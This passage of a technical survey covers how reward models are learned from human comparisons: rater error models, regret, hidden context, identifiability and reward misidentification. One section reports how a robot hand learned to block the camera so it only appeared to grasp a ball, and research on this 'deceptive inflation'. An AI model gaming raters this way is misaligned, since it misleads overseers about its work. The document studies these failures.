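where $N$ is the total number of steps that raters watch, $L$ is the length of a clip and $\nu$ is the largest error in a rater's guess about the future. Longer clips mean fewer clips, which increases the first term. In shorter clips, more of the score depends on the rater's guess, which increases the second. When Assmus and colleagues varied both quantities for a simulated running robot, the best length rose with the amount of viewing, as the formula suggests.

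In tests on three simulated robots against three other methods that use no reward model but ask about whole runs, SP3O with at least one of its clip lengths did best when runs were longest. The simulated raters followed the assumed model, using the rest of the actual run in place of a guess about how the clip would continue. This is a fair test of the algorithm, but it doesn't show whether people extrapolate in this way.

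The method also uses many answers. In these experiments, the program collected 50 answers about every pair and updated the policy 100 times. With 1,000-step runs and 50-step clips, that comes to about 4.5 million answers. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only settings where feedback is easy to get, and suggest using an AI rater or a learned model of the answers. A learned model would bring back some of the problems of a reward model.

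They also used SP3O to make a language model's text less toxic, comparing single sentences instead of complete passages. SP3O did better than one of the two alternatives and about as well as the other, and its advantage grew with longer passages. A program chose the less toxic sentence, so the comparisons involved no extrapolation.

### What regret requires

Regret fits people's answers better than partial return does, but it assumes that raters can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues designed the van's world so that bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is hard to find, and regret still did well. For many other tasks, people may know much less. A rater can see that a robot is rotating in the right direction for a backflip without knowing which joint movements would be best. SP3O's assumption is easier to meet in such cases, because the rater only has to guess what this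 robot will do next.

Calculating regret also requires more information than calculating partial return. A program calculates partial return by adding up the rewards in the clip. To calculate regret for a candidate reward function, it needs the best possible policy's expected return under that function, which can change whenever the fitting procedure adjusts a weight.

The 2022 algorithm avoided most of this work by preparing a set of policies in advance. For each policy, it calculated how much of each feature the van would collect starting from each cell, such as the number of brick cells it would cross. A policy's value under any candidate prices is then the sum of these totals, weighted by the prices. The algorithm uses the highest value among the prepared policies to approximate the best possible value.

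Suppose one policy takes the van to the destination over five white cells and another takes it over three brick cells. Under the true rewards, their returns are 45 and 44, so the estimate is 45. If the candidate reward for brick changes from −2 to −1, the second policy's return becomes 47, and so does the estimate, without any new planning.

For the human data, the researchers prepared policies for about 70 reward functions and removed any that were optimal under the true prices, so that the set did not already contain the answer. The algorithm still needed three things that a program learning from comparisons alone would not have: a correct model of how the van moves, the six features, and the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Fitting was also slower than with partial return, and the loss sometimes jumped during training.

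Only some of this is knowledge of the task. If the van's owner wanted something different, the list of features might have to change, but the model of how the van moves would stay the same. Knox and colleagues suggest that a neural network could learn the features. They also note that inverse reinforcement learning required the same repeated planning, and that researchers in that field have made progress on the problem. They did not test their regret algorithm on a task with camera images or a complicated reward.

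Designers may not have to choose just one model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose asking people different questions and keeping the answers separate. A program could learn from comparisons of outcomes that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and from comparisons of decisions that buying the ticket was a mistake.

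## How errors, disagreement and unseen events affect comparisons

Fitting a reward with the Bradley-Terry formula relies on several other assumptions about raters, whether they judge by partial return or by regret. It assumes that their errors become rare as the difference between clips grows, that they all share one reward function, and that they can see everything that matters. When they choose among more than two clips, it also assumes that each clip's appeal doesn't depend on the others. Raters sometimes violate each of these assumptions. Collecting more answers can average out random errors, but it only reinforces a mistake that every rater makes.

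### Raters who slip, skip or forget

Nearly every method that fits a reward to comparisons relies on the formula, which assigns almost no probability to a labeling mistake when one trajectory is clearly better. Most early tests could not show how much such mistakes harm learning, because their synthetic labels contained no errors.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built simulated raters with known flaws. Their raters prefer clip A to clip B with probability

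$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{\beta S_A}}{e^{\beta S_A}+e^{\beta S_B}}, \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in a clip, $\beta$ sets how consistent the rater is, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the rater forgets. A perfect rater has an infinite $\beta$, a $\gamma$ of 1, and always picks the higher sum. Each flawed rater differs from the perfect one in one respect:

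- The noisy rater has a $\beta$ of 1, so it errs exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes.
- The mistaken rater gives the wrong answer one time in ten, however different the clips are.
- The forgetful rater has a $\gamma$ of 0.9. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry 65% of the weight.
- The tying rater calls two clips equal if their sums differ by less than a tenth of what the agent currently earns, on average, in a clip of that length.
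- The skipping rater gives no answer if neither clip earns that much.

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports *PEBBLE*'s performance with each of these raters as a share of what an agent achieves with the true reward.

| Rater | Two-legged walker, 1,000 labels | Four-legged walker, 2,000 labels | Pressing a button, 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
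| Perfect | 85% | 94% | 72% |
| Tying | 88% | 110% | 77% |
| Skipping | 85% | 100% | 75% |
| Forgetful | 79% | 93% | 68% |
| Noisy | 81% | 56% | 72% |
| Mistaken | 76% | 55% | 57% |

The standard deviations range from 13 to 26 points, so the small differences mean little. Getting one answer in ten wrong did the most harm on all three tasks. On the four-legged walker, the noisy rater did almost as much harm, even though it erred exactly as the learner assumed. Errors can therefore do considerable harm even when the learner models them correctly.

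Ties and skipped questions did no harm and may have helped. Lee and colleagues also found that they could be more useful than perfect answers on the four-legged walker, which is a good reason to let raters say that two clips are equal. Forgetting the earlier part of a clip did little harm, perhaps because the end of a walking clip looks much like the beginning.

### Softening, discarding and flipping answers

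Christiano and colleagues (2017) allowed for mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Lee and colleagues built the same error rate into the labels instead, replacing 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, and gained very little. This may be because softening the labels barely reduces the effect of a mistaken answer on training. When a rater picks a clip that the reward model scores 5 points lower than the other, the 2017 method cuts the slope of the loss from 0.99 to 0.11, while softened labels cut it only to 0.94. The poor result with softened labels is therefore not evidence against the 2017 method.

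In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to find and remove the wrong answers. They first showed that when the share of wrong answers given to *PEBBLE* rose from 10% to 30%, the two-legged walker's return fell from 749 to 431 and success at pressing a button fell from 93% to 22%, even though the agents had twice as many answers to learn from.

Their program checks every answer against the current reward model. It keeps answers that are reasonably likely under the model, flips those with a probability below one in a thousand, and ignores the rest. Early in training it keeps more of the unlikely answers, because an unfamiliar clip can produce a surprising answer that is correct. The reward model is first trained to predict the agent's exploration bonus, so its predictions aren't completely random when the program starts using them to check answers. With 30% of answers wrong, the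 walker's return was 741 and the success rate on the button task was 80%.

The program may wrongly discard a correction. If an agent has found behaviour that the reward model scores highly but people hate, the first rater to object will seem badly mistaken to the program, and flipping that answer would reinforce the behaviour. The 2017 method depended on raters catching such problems during training. Most of Cheng and colleagues' tests used randomly flipped labels, so those tests can't measure how often this would happen.

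Muslimani and colleagues changed the loss instead of the answers. For one comparison, theirs is

$$1 - y\tanh\big(\alpha(R_A - R_B)\big)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the rater chose A and −1 if the rater chose B, and $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. The curve is flat at both ends, so an answer that strongly contradicts the reward model hardly changes it. They prove that, as $\alpha$ grows, random errors stop affecting which reward function fits best, as long as the rater is right more often than wrong about every pair. But a flat curve also makes it hard to correct a model that is confidently wrong.

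### Error rates in people

Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach the Hopper robot a backflip, telling them only the goal. The students disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward on nearly 40% of their answers. With 100 answers, the filtering method still learned to do repeated backflips and clearly outperformed *PEBBLE*.

The 40% probably overstates how often the students were wrong, because an error rate depends on what the answers are supposed to measure. The students disagreed with the 2017 reward, which produced a backflip that OpenAI itself thought was less elegant than the one learned from human answers. Similarly, in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, people who had not been steered agreed with partial return only 49% to 60% of the time, but their answers were closer to regret.

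Muslimani and colleagues tested their loss on human answers. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, one of the researchers judged 148 pairs of clips. Agents trained with the new loss landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% with cross-entropy. On Reacher, the simulated arm, the average return was −23 with the new loss and −31 with cross-entropy. On Hopper, the two losses did about equally well. None of these differences was statistically significant. Agents trained on the true rewards did far better in all three tasks, with a return of −3 on Reacher, and the new loss did not close most of that gap.

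Muslimani and colleagues contrast their use of human answers with the usual reliance on synthetic ones. Most results on simulated robots since 2017 do come from synthetic answers, and the accompanying human tests are small. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) used five volunteers, and *PAWS* (2026) used ten. Language models are the main exception, because developers have trained them on tens of thousands of human comparisons. Synthetic answers can show whether an algorithm recovers a reward from answers of an assumed kind, but not whether people answer that way.

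### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No model of a rater will be exactly right, and even a small error in the model might ruin the learned reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that this can happen when the reward is learned from demonstrations. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one.

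This imaginary person is very contrived. Their behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions that happen to be in the data. Hong and colleagues therefore also looked for conditions that rule out such cases. The main one is that the probability of an action must be strongly log-concave in the reward's weights. Roughly, once raising a weight has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Under this condition,

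$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{w}-w\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{person}\,\Vert\,\text{model})\big]$$

Here $w$ is the true set of weights and $\hat{w}$ the inferred one. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's actual choices, and $c$ is larger when the choices depend more sharply on the weights. Halving $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ halves the upper bound on the squared error in the weights.

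Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the assumed model of a person's behavior affect the reward a program infers. They used simulated people who planned short-sightedly or misunderstood how the environment worked, and demonstrations from ten real people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they reached the pad. The program's estimate of where they wanted to land improved steadily as the assumed model came closer to how they played.

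That is encouraging for building better models of raters, though nobody in this study compared clips. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the Bradley-Terry formula never reverses direction in the way the condition forbids. Real raters might, and there is no such guarantee when the reward is a neural network.

### Near-duplicate options

Ziegler and colleagues applied the formula to choices among four texts, and Bıyık and colleagues applied it to demonstrations, treating each as a choice among all possible trajectories. In this form, adding an option lowers the probability of every other option by the same proportion, even if the new option nearly duplicates one of them.

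Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this with pictures of routes around an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% of people chose the left one. Another group saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right. The formula predicts that 23% of this group would choose the left route, but 41% did. People seem to have treated the three similar routes as more or less one option.

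A learner that assumes the formula holds would draw the wrong conclusion from these choices. If 41% of people choose left and the other 59% are split evenly among three routes on the right, the learner would infer that the left route's reward is 0.73 points higher than each right route's. The formula would then predict that 68% of people choose left when there are only two routes, but the actual figure was 47.5%.

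Bobu and colleagues correct for this by dividing each trajectory's strength by the number of similar trajectories, with closer ones counting more:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi,\xi')}$$

where $s$ measures how similar two trajectories' features are. This predicts 47.5% for the left route, which is closer to what people did. When 12 people demonstrated tasks on a robot arm, the correction usually made the reward inferred from a single demonstration depend less on which alternative trajectories the program had sampled. When the program pooled all 12 demonstrations, however, the correction made the results less consistent. It also needs a list of features to measure similarity, which brings back some of the designer's work.

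Showing raters only two clips avoids the problem within a single question, but not fully across many questions if raters disagree.

### Raters who want different things

The contractors who compared Atari clips in 2017 sometimes disagreed, but the program fitted a single reward function to all their answers. Language model developers also pool answers from many people. Methods that learn a passenger's reward weights from only that passenger's answers don't have to assume that everyone wants the same thing.

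Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity and the instruction the rater was following. Anthropic, for instance, combined comparisons in which raters were asked to choose the more helpful response with others in which they were asked to choose the more harmless one.

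One published example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users would be 1 point better off without this information, while the other 20% would be 20 points worse off. Including it is then worth an average of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1, or 3.2 points per user. But the comparisons only show that 80% of users prefer an answer without it, so the learned reward puts that answer 1.4 points ahead. The formula infers the size of a preference from how often raters disagree, which here doesn't reflect how much the information matters to each user.

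Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited answers about evenly sampled pairs, the learned reward ranks options by their Borda count, a voting score equal to each option's average chance of beating the others. Suppose raters judge three ways a car might drive: overtaking quickly (A), overtaking with plenty of room (B) and never overtaking (C). Three in five raters rank them A, B, C, and the rest rank them B, C, A. The learned reward ranks B first, because B's average chance of winning is 70% and A's is 60%, even though most raters prefer A to B.

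| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Option A beats every other option head to head, yet option B has the highest average. A fitted Bradley-Terry model puts B about 0.3 points above A and predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. Without option C in the comparisons, the model would have put A ahead. The learned ranking of two clips can thus depend on which other clips the program showed.

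B may well be the better choice here, because nobody ranks it last. But nobody decided to use this voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from people's preferences contains some rule for combining them, whether or not its designers intended one. It also notes that, unlike in an election, the options change as the model learns. Raters can also gain by lying under this rule. If the three raters who like A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

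As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that raters may have disagreed for reasons missing from the model's input. When trained on the combined helpful and harmless comparisons, the model detected the conflict between the two aims. Penalising uncertain scores also made it much less likely to favour answers in which a chatbot had been tricked into complying with a harmful request. The method shows designers where preferences may conflict, but they still have to decide whose should win.

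### When the rater cannot see what happened

In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand trained from human comparisons to grasp a ball. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

Filtering out errors would not have helped, because every rater saw the same misleading view and they could all agree on the wrong answer. The simulated raters in *B-Pref* can't reproduce this failure because they calculate their answers from the true reward at every step.

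In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) mathematically model raters who see only part of what happened, form a belief about the rest, and choose the clip with the higher expected reward under that belief. An agent trained on these raters' answers learns to maximise how well it seems to have done.

Suppose a successful grasp is worth 1 point and the hand succeeds half the time in plain view, earning 0.5 on average. If it blocks the camera and raters think there is an 80% chance that it is holding the ball, it earns 0.8 without touching the ball. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which an agent gives up some performance to make good work visible. For example, a hand that grasps reliably might waste time turning the ball towards the camera. They prove that if an agent maximises apparent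 reward and its policy is still suboptimal, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best policy.

In the 2017 method, the agent can learn to deceive raters without intending to. It only has to block the camera by accident once and get a higher reward for it. Better camera angles help when designers know what raters are missing. Lang and colleagues also consider giving the learner a model of what raters see and believe. This can sometimes correct the reward, but someone has to supply an accurate model.

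### Asking for more than a choice

Raters can also say how much better one clip is. A program would need many repeated comparisons to estimate that raters pick a clip 88% of the time, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means that the clip's total reward is 2 points higher. A rater who gives a strength of 0.88 provides the same target in one answer, if people use the scale to express that probability.

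In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) let the label be any number from 0 to 1, to show the strength of a preference, and otherwise kept the 2017 loss. They report higher rewards on simulated robots than with plain choices. However, their algorithm computes the strength from the winning clip's true reward instead of the difference between the two clips' rewards. If rewards range from 0 to 100, a clip worth 90 beats one worth 89 with a strength of 0.95, while a clip worth 30 beats one worth 0 with a strength of only 0.65. A person would probably have a stronger preference in the second case, so these results provide little evidence about how well human judgments of strength would work.

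Asking people for their reasons might help show which part of a clip mattered. Basu and colleagues had found that naming the decisive feature helped when a designer had listed the features. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) tried using reasons with a neural network. For 350 pairs of clips of a simulated off-road robot, a person chose the better clip and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The network learned to predict both the choice and the reasons, and the team added its reward to a hand-written reward for reaching the goal.

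They also tried a simple penalty on rewards that were large or changed abruptly from step to step. Three people who didn't know which policy was which compared the results. The ranges below cover two weights on the learned reward.

| Reward model trained with | Robot reached the goal | Preferred in blind comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65–67% | 23–33% |
| Choices and reasons | 68–73% | 65–67% |
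| Choices and penalty | 75–82% | 68–82% |
| Choices, reasons and penalty | 73–78% | 67–80% |

Adding reasons to the choices worked much better than using choices alone, but the penalty did at least as well and required nothing more from the rater. With only 350 answers, the reasons may have helped mainly by keeping the network from fitting chance patterns in the data.

In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) had people watch a single trajectory and say how to improve it, such as "move farther from the stove", instead of choosing between two trajectories. One network encodes the trajectory as a list of numbers, and another does the same for the sentence. Adding the two lists represents an imaginary improved trajectory, and the program fits a reward that scores it higher than the original. The program also assumes that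 the person mentioned the most important improvement, so the imaginary trajectory should score higher than those that other sentences would have produced.

In a study with a real robot arm, users rated this method 23.9% higher than learning from ordinary comparisons, and it was 11.3% more time-efficient. The networks must first learn what the sentences mean from pairs of trajectories, each pair with a description of how the two differ. For the simulated tasks, the researchers built these descriptions from features they had listed by hand, such as the arm's height and speed.

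## What comparisons leave undetermined

Even if raters share one goal, see everything that happens and answer as many questions as the program asks, many different reward functions will still fit their answers. Often these functions lead to the same behaviour, so it doesn't matter which one the program picks. But some lead to opposite behaviour, and then the outcome depends on what the designers built in, knowingly or not, before the first question.

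Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons answered according to that model would determine which policies are best. Short proofs show that the partial return model often fails this test.

### Adding a constant to every step

A constant added to the reward at every step cancels out when two clips are equally long, so comparing them gives no information about the constant. Whether the constant matters depends on how runs end.

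If all runs have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes every return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. But suppose a run ends when the agent reaches a goal five steps away, or after 100 steps if it never gets there. With a reward of −1 per step, going straight to the goal gives a return of −5 and never reaching it gives −100. Adding 2 to every step changes these returns to 5 and 100, so the agent does best by staying away from the goal.

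Tasks that end on success typically have this problem, and even a list of the right features may not prevent it. Every move of the delivery van ends on white road, brick, the destination or a sheep, so raising the rewards for all four by the same amount adds a constant to every step. That constant cancels out when both clips in a pair have the same number of moves, which is how the van's learned rewards could go so badly wrong.

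Someone has to choose the constant added to the reward at every step or keep it from affecting behavior, as Christiano and colleagues did by giving robot runs a fixed length. Making every reward negative suits only tasks that the agent should finish, because it encourages the agent to end the run.

### Perfect answers give order but not size

Suppose an agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. The agent should gamble if the prize is 11, because the gamble is then worth 0.5 on average, but not if the prize is 9, because it is then worth −0.5. A rater who judges by partial return and never errs will rank winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing, in both cases, so the learner cannot determine from these comparisons whether the agent should gamble.

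A rater who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about the size of the prize than one who never does, because the error rate depends on it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the rater would wrongly choose the safe clip over the winning one about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were 11, and once in 8,000 if it were 9. Such errors are too rare to measure in practice. If all the amounts were a tenth as large, the rater would choose the winning clip 75% of the time for a prize of 1.1 and 71% for a prize of 0.9, but it would still take well over a thousand repeated comparisons to tell these rates apart with any confidence.

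Comparisons of short clips can fail to identify the best route even when nothing in the task is random. Suppose an agent can leave a building by a one-step shortcut with a penalty of 10, or by a longer route of two steps that each have the same penalty, either 4 or 6. In single-step clips, a step on the longer route beats the shortcut in both cases. But the longer route's total penalty is either 8, which makes it better than the shortcut, or 12, which makes it worse. Two-step clips would settle this example, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct a similar task for any fixed clip length.

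Single-step clips, which are standard in chatbot training, also leave the discount factor undetermined. An agent might have to choose between 2 points now and 3 points one step later. Comparisons of single steps can show that 3 points are better than 2, but not how much a delay reduces their value. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 2.7 points now, so the agent should wait. With a factor of 0.5, it is worth 1.5, so the agent should take the 2 points.

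Regret avoids all of these failures. The proof assumes that raters judge by regret, that they compare every possible pair of clips of some length infinitely often, and that the program searches all reward functions and finds one that fits their answers perfectly. A clip's regret is zero if every action in it is a best action, and positive otherwise. The clips that no other clip beats more than half the time therefore contain only best actions, and together they show the best actions in every state. Any reward function that fits the answers perfectly must rank the same clips highest, so it has the same best policies. This holds even if the rater makes mistakes, as long as the clip with less regret wins more than half the time.

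This is a strong result, but a rater who judges by regret already knows how the task should be done, and people's answers in the van environment matched regret only loosely.

### How much unlimited comparisons can fix

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) contains mathematical results that seem more favorable to partial return. It assumes a finite number of states, a known discount factor and unlimited data, and works out exactly which changes to a reward function would leave the data the same.

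If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula and compare clips of any length, their choices determine the reward for every possible step, with no freedom to add a constant. This differs from the result of Knox and colleagues because the clips are different. Skalse and colleagues let raters compare a single step with an empty clip, whose rewards sum to zero. If raters choose the step over the empty clip 27% of the time, its reward must be about −1. Nobody can watch an empty clip, but comparing one step with two steps of the same kind would give the same information if people add up rewards.

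Comparisons of complete runs leave more open. Suppose someone adds 5 points whenever the agent enters a certain room and subtracts 5 when it leaves. Over a run that starts and ends outside the room, these changes cancel, so comparisons of complete runs cannot detect them. The general form of this change is called potential shaping:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, $s'$ is the state after the step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Potential shaping never changes which policies are best. The table lists what different kinds of comparison leave undetermined.

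| What raters compare | What stays open | Can the best policy in the same task change? |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of any length, with Bradley-Terry errors | Rewards for impossible steps | No |
| Complete runs, with Bradley-Terry errors | Potential shaping that is equal in all start states; rewards for unreachable steps | No |
| Clips of any length, without errors | The unit of reward, and in some tasks relative sizes | Yes, if outcomes involve chance |
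| Gambles over complete runs, without errors | As for complete runs with errors, plus the unit | No |

Oddly, a fallible rater is more informative than a perfect one. The extra information comes entirely from the exact pattern of the rater's errors, as in the example of the prizes, and Skalse and colleagues warn that other kinds of error would not provide it. Real raters' errors have many other causes, so it would be a mistake to count on getting this information from them.

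Reward functions that fit the same judgments can lead to different decisions in a new environment. Suppose judgments of decisions have shown that a gamble with even odds is worth 0.5 on average. Winning and losing could then be worth 11 and −10, or 1 and 0. If the chance of winning falls to one in ten, the gamble is worth −7.9 under the first pair and 0.1 under the second. An agent that had learned the second pair when the first was correct would keep gambling.

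Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. It applies to any data that depend on the reward only through how good each action is on average, as regret does. If actions start to have different consequences, the learned reward for those actions could be anything. Comparisons of outcomes would have shown how bad losing was. So asking about regret is safer if the environment stays the same, and asking about outcomes is safer if it may change. Combining two kinds of data narrows the possible reward functions whenever each contains information the other lacks, which supports Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' proposal to ask both questions.

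### Telling goals from mistakes

All of these theorems take the preference model as given. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn about a person without assuming a preference model. They describe the person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, including mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward function can explain it given a suitable planner.

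In their example, a poker player named Alice has a very strong hand and calls instead of folding. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has an even better hand. Her call fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this situation.

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists usually do, doesn't reliably rule out absurd explanations of a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Since the planner and the reward together generate the behaviour, this program can't be much shorter than the shortest one for the behaviour itself. Some absurd explanations come close to that minimum, such as that the person wants nothing and simply behaves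 as she does, or that her only goal is to do exactly what she does. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program, so a person who pursues a goal is about as simple to describe as one who wants the opposite and always gets it wrong.

They also argue that the explanation people would accept as reasonable is considerably longer than the absurd ones. It has to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* makes the same point, that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does.

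This is the weakest part of the case. An explanation can contain more information than the data and still be the shortest way to generate them. The laws of physics and the starting state of the universe imply what would have happened in experiments nobody ran, which a record of events doesn't, yet physicists hope that the laws are the shortest way to generate that record. Human goals and biases could likewise be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, even if describing them takes a lot of information. Armstrong and Mindermann present this step as a conjecture. The problem of reversed goals doesn't depend on it, though, and seems to me much harder to solve by appealing to simplicity.

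Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about behaviour in general, which includes choosing between clips. If we flip the sign of every reward and assume that the rater usually picks the worse clip, the Bradley-Terry formula gives every answer the same probability as before. Programs that learn from comparisons rule this out by assuming that raters are right more often than wrong. That assumption is hard to object to, but Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they concern what counts as a goal or a mistake and no observation can establish them.

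The learner still can't distinguish a rater who judges by regret from one who adds up rewards equal to the optimal advantage, because both give the same answers. It therefore can't tell, for example, whether walking is penalized in itself.

Unlike an observer of everyday behaviour, researchers can reduce this ambiguity by telling raters what to judge and by testing a preference model on a task whose reward they already know, as Knox and colleagues did by teaching people the van's prices. Applying that model to a new task still requires an assumption, but a much smaller one than Armstrong and Mindermann's argument might suggest. They don't conclude that the problem is hopeless either. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that a program could in principle use.

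### Rewards that predict the answers and still fail

With limited data, a reward function can also fit the comparisons for the wrong reasons. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happened under conditions very favourable to the learner. It used three simulated tasks: moving an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The runs varied in quality because they came from an expert policy made to act at random between 0% and 100% of the time. Each task had error-free synthetic labels for every pair of 324 runs, or 52,326 comparisons, and the reward network received all the information it needed.

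| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

Weak training can't explain the agents' failures, because the learned rewards scored the failing agents above the successful ones. On Reacher, the average score under the learned reward was 45 for the agent trained on it and 3 for the agent trained on the true reward.

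In the feeding task, nearly all the runs approached the mouth from the front. The true reward depended on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the network learned to reward moving the spoon further in the direction of the mouth. Both rewards rose until the spoon reached the mouth. After that, the learned reward kept rising as the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

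On Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun. The reward network had 13 inputs, but the true reward used only five: the arm's position relative to the target and the two motor commands. The other eight included joint speed. Fast movement happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards in the data, so the network gave joint speed a small positive weight. The trained agent spun far faster than in any run in the data, so this small weight produced a huge predicted reward. Performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs, and removing them all improved it drastically.

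*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of mistake "reward confusion". A similar mistake can happen even when the reward is correct. In the game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right, so agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

More data and larger networks did not reliably solve the problem. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6% to 60%, but success at scratching only from 0% to 1%. Tien and colleagues also measured how far two networks were from the true reward, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. The larger network was closer on the runs it had learned from (0.21 against 0.23) but further away on the trained agents' behaviour (0.71 against 0.60). When they introduced errors, some networks that predicted 99.5% of validation comparisons correctly led to worse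 behaviour than networks that predicted 98.5%.

Half-Cheetah was an exception, as the rewards learned from its two larger data sets were roughly right. Tien and colleagues attribute this to a true reward that depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is another reason not to generalise from success on the standard running robots. In 2026, Luo and colleagues' tests of Robometer showed that the problem persists with much larger reward models.

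### Training a new agent on an old reward

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by how well the agent trained alongside it performs. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) instead froze the reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch, as Ibarz and colleagues had done for a few Atari games. McKinney and colleagues argue that if the new agent fails, the method has used the comparisons to learn a policy but hasn't really learned a reward.

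McKinney and colleagues used Half-Cheetah and synthetic labels, and varied how much the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With more training, the original agents did better and the new agents did worse. When the original agent trained for eight million steps in total, most of the clips showed it running well. With one million, the clips covered bad, middling and good running more evenly. They suspect that a reward fitted mostly to good running gives poor guidance to an untrained agent, which needs a reward that can rank one bad attempt above another.

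In a small grid task, the agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms, so the clips rarely showed the other room. A single reward network sometimes gave spuriously high rewards to places in that other room, and new agents went there and earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks lowered these rewards, and then every new agent did at least as well as the original one. The original agents did equally well with one network or five, so testing only them, as is usual, would not have revealed the difference. These experiments are small, and McKinney and colleagues didn't find the effect of extra practice in their grid tasks.

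### What the remedies fix

Removing irrelevant inputs helped on Reacher, as people who favor hand-designed features would expect. It didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward depends on. Removing a relevant input can be much worse. In another test with the feeding task, agents succeeded 97% of the time when the reward network had information about the food and 4% when it didn't. Without that information, the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward network needed the information.

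The scratching task shows what a good designer can add. The robot has to touch the right spot, move a little between contacts and not press too hard. The network had all the necessary measurements but never learned to combine them. When Tien and colleagues added an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched, performance improved drastically. A designer's list of features thus prevents the network from relying on coincidences, but it fails completely when it omits something.

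Choosing varied pairs can reduce these coincidences. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) choose all the pairs before anyone compares them. Their program first learns how the environment responds to actions. It then looks for two policies whose feature totals should differ in a way that earlier pairs haven't covered. If the earlier drives differed mainly in speed, the next two might have the same speed but different gaps to the car ahead. The same pairs can be used to learn any reward that is a weighted sum of those features.

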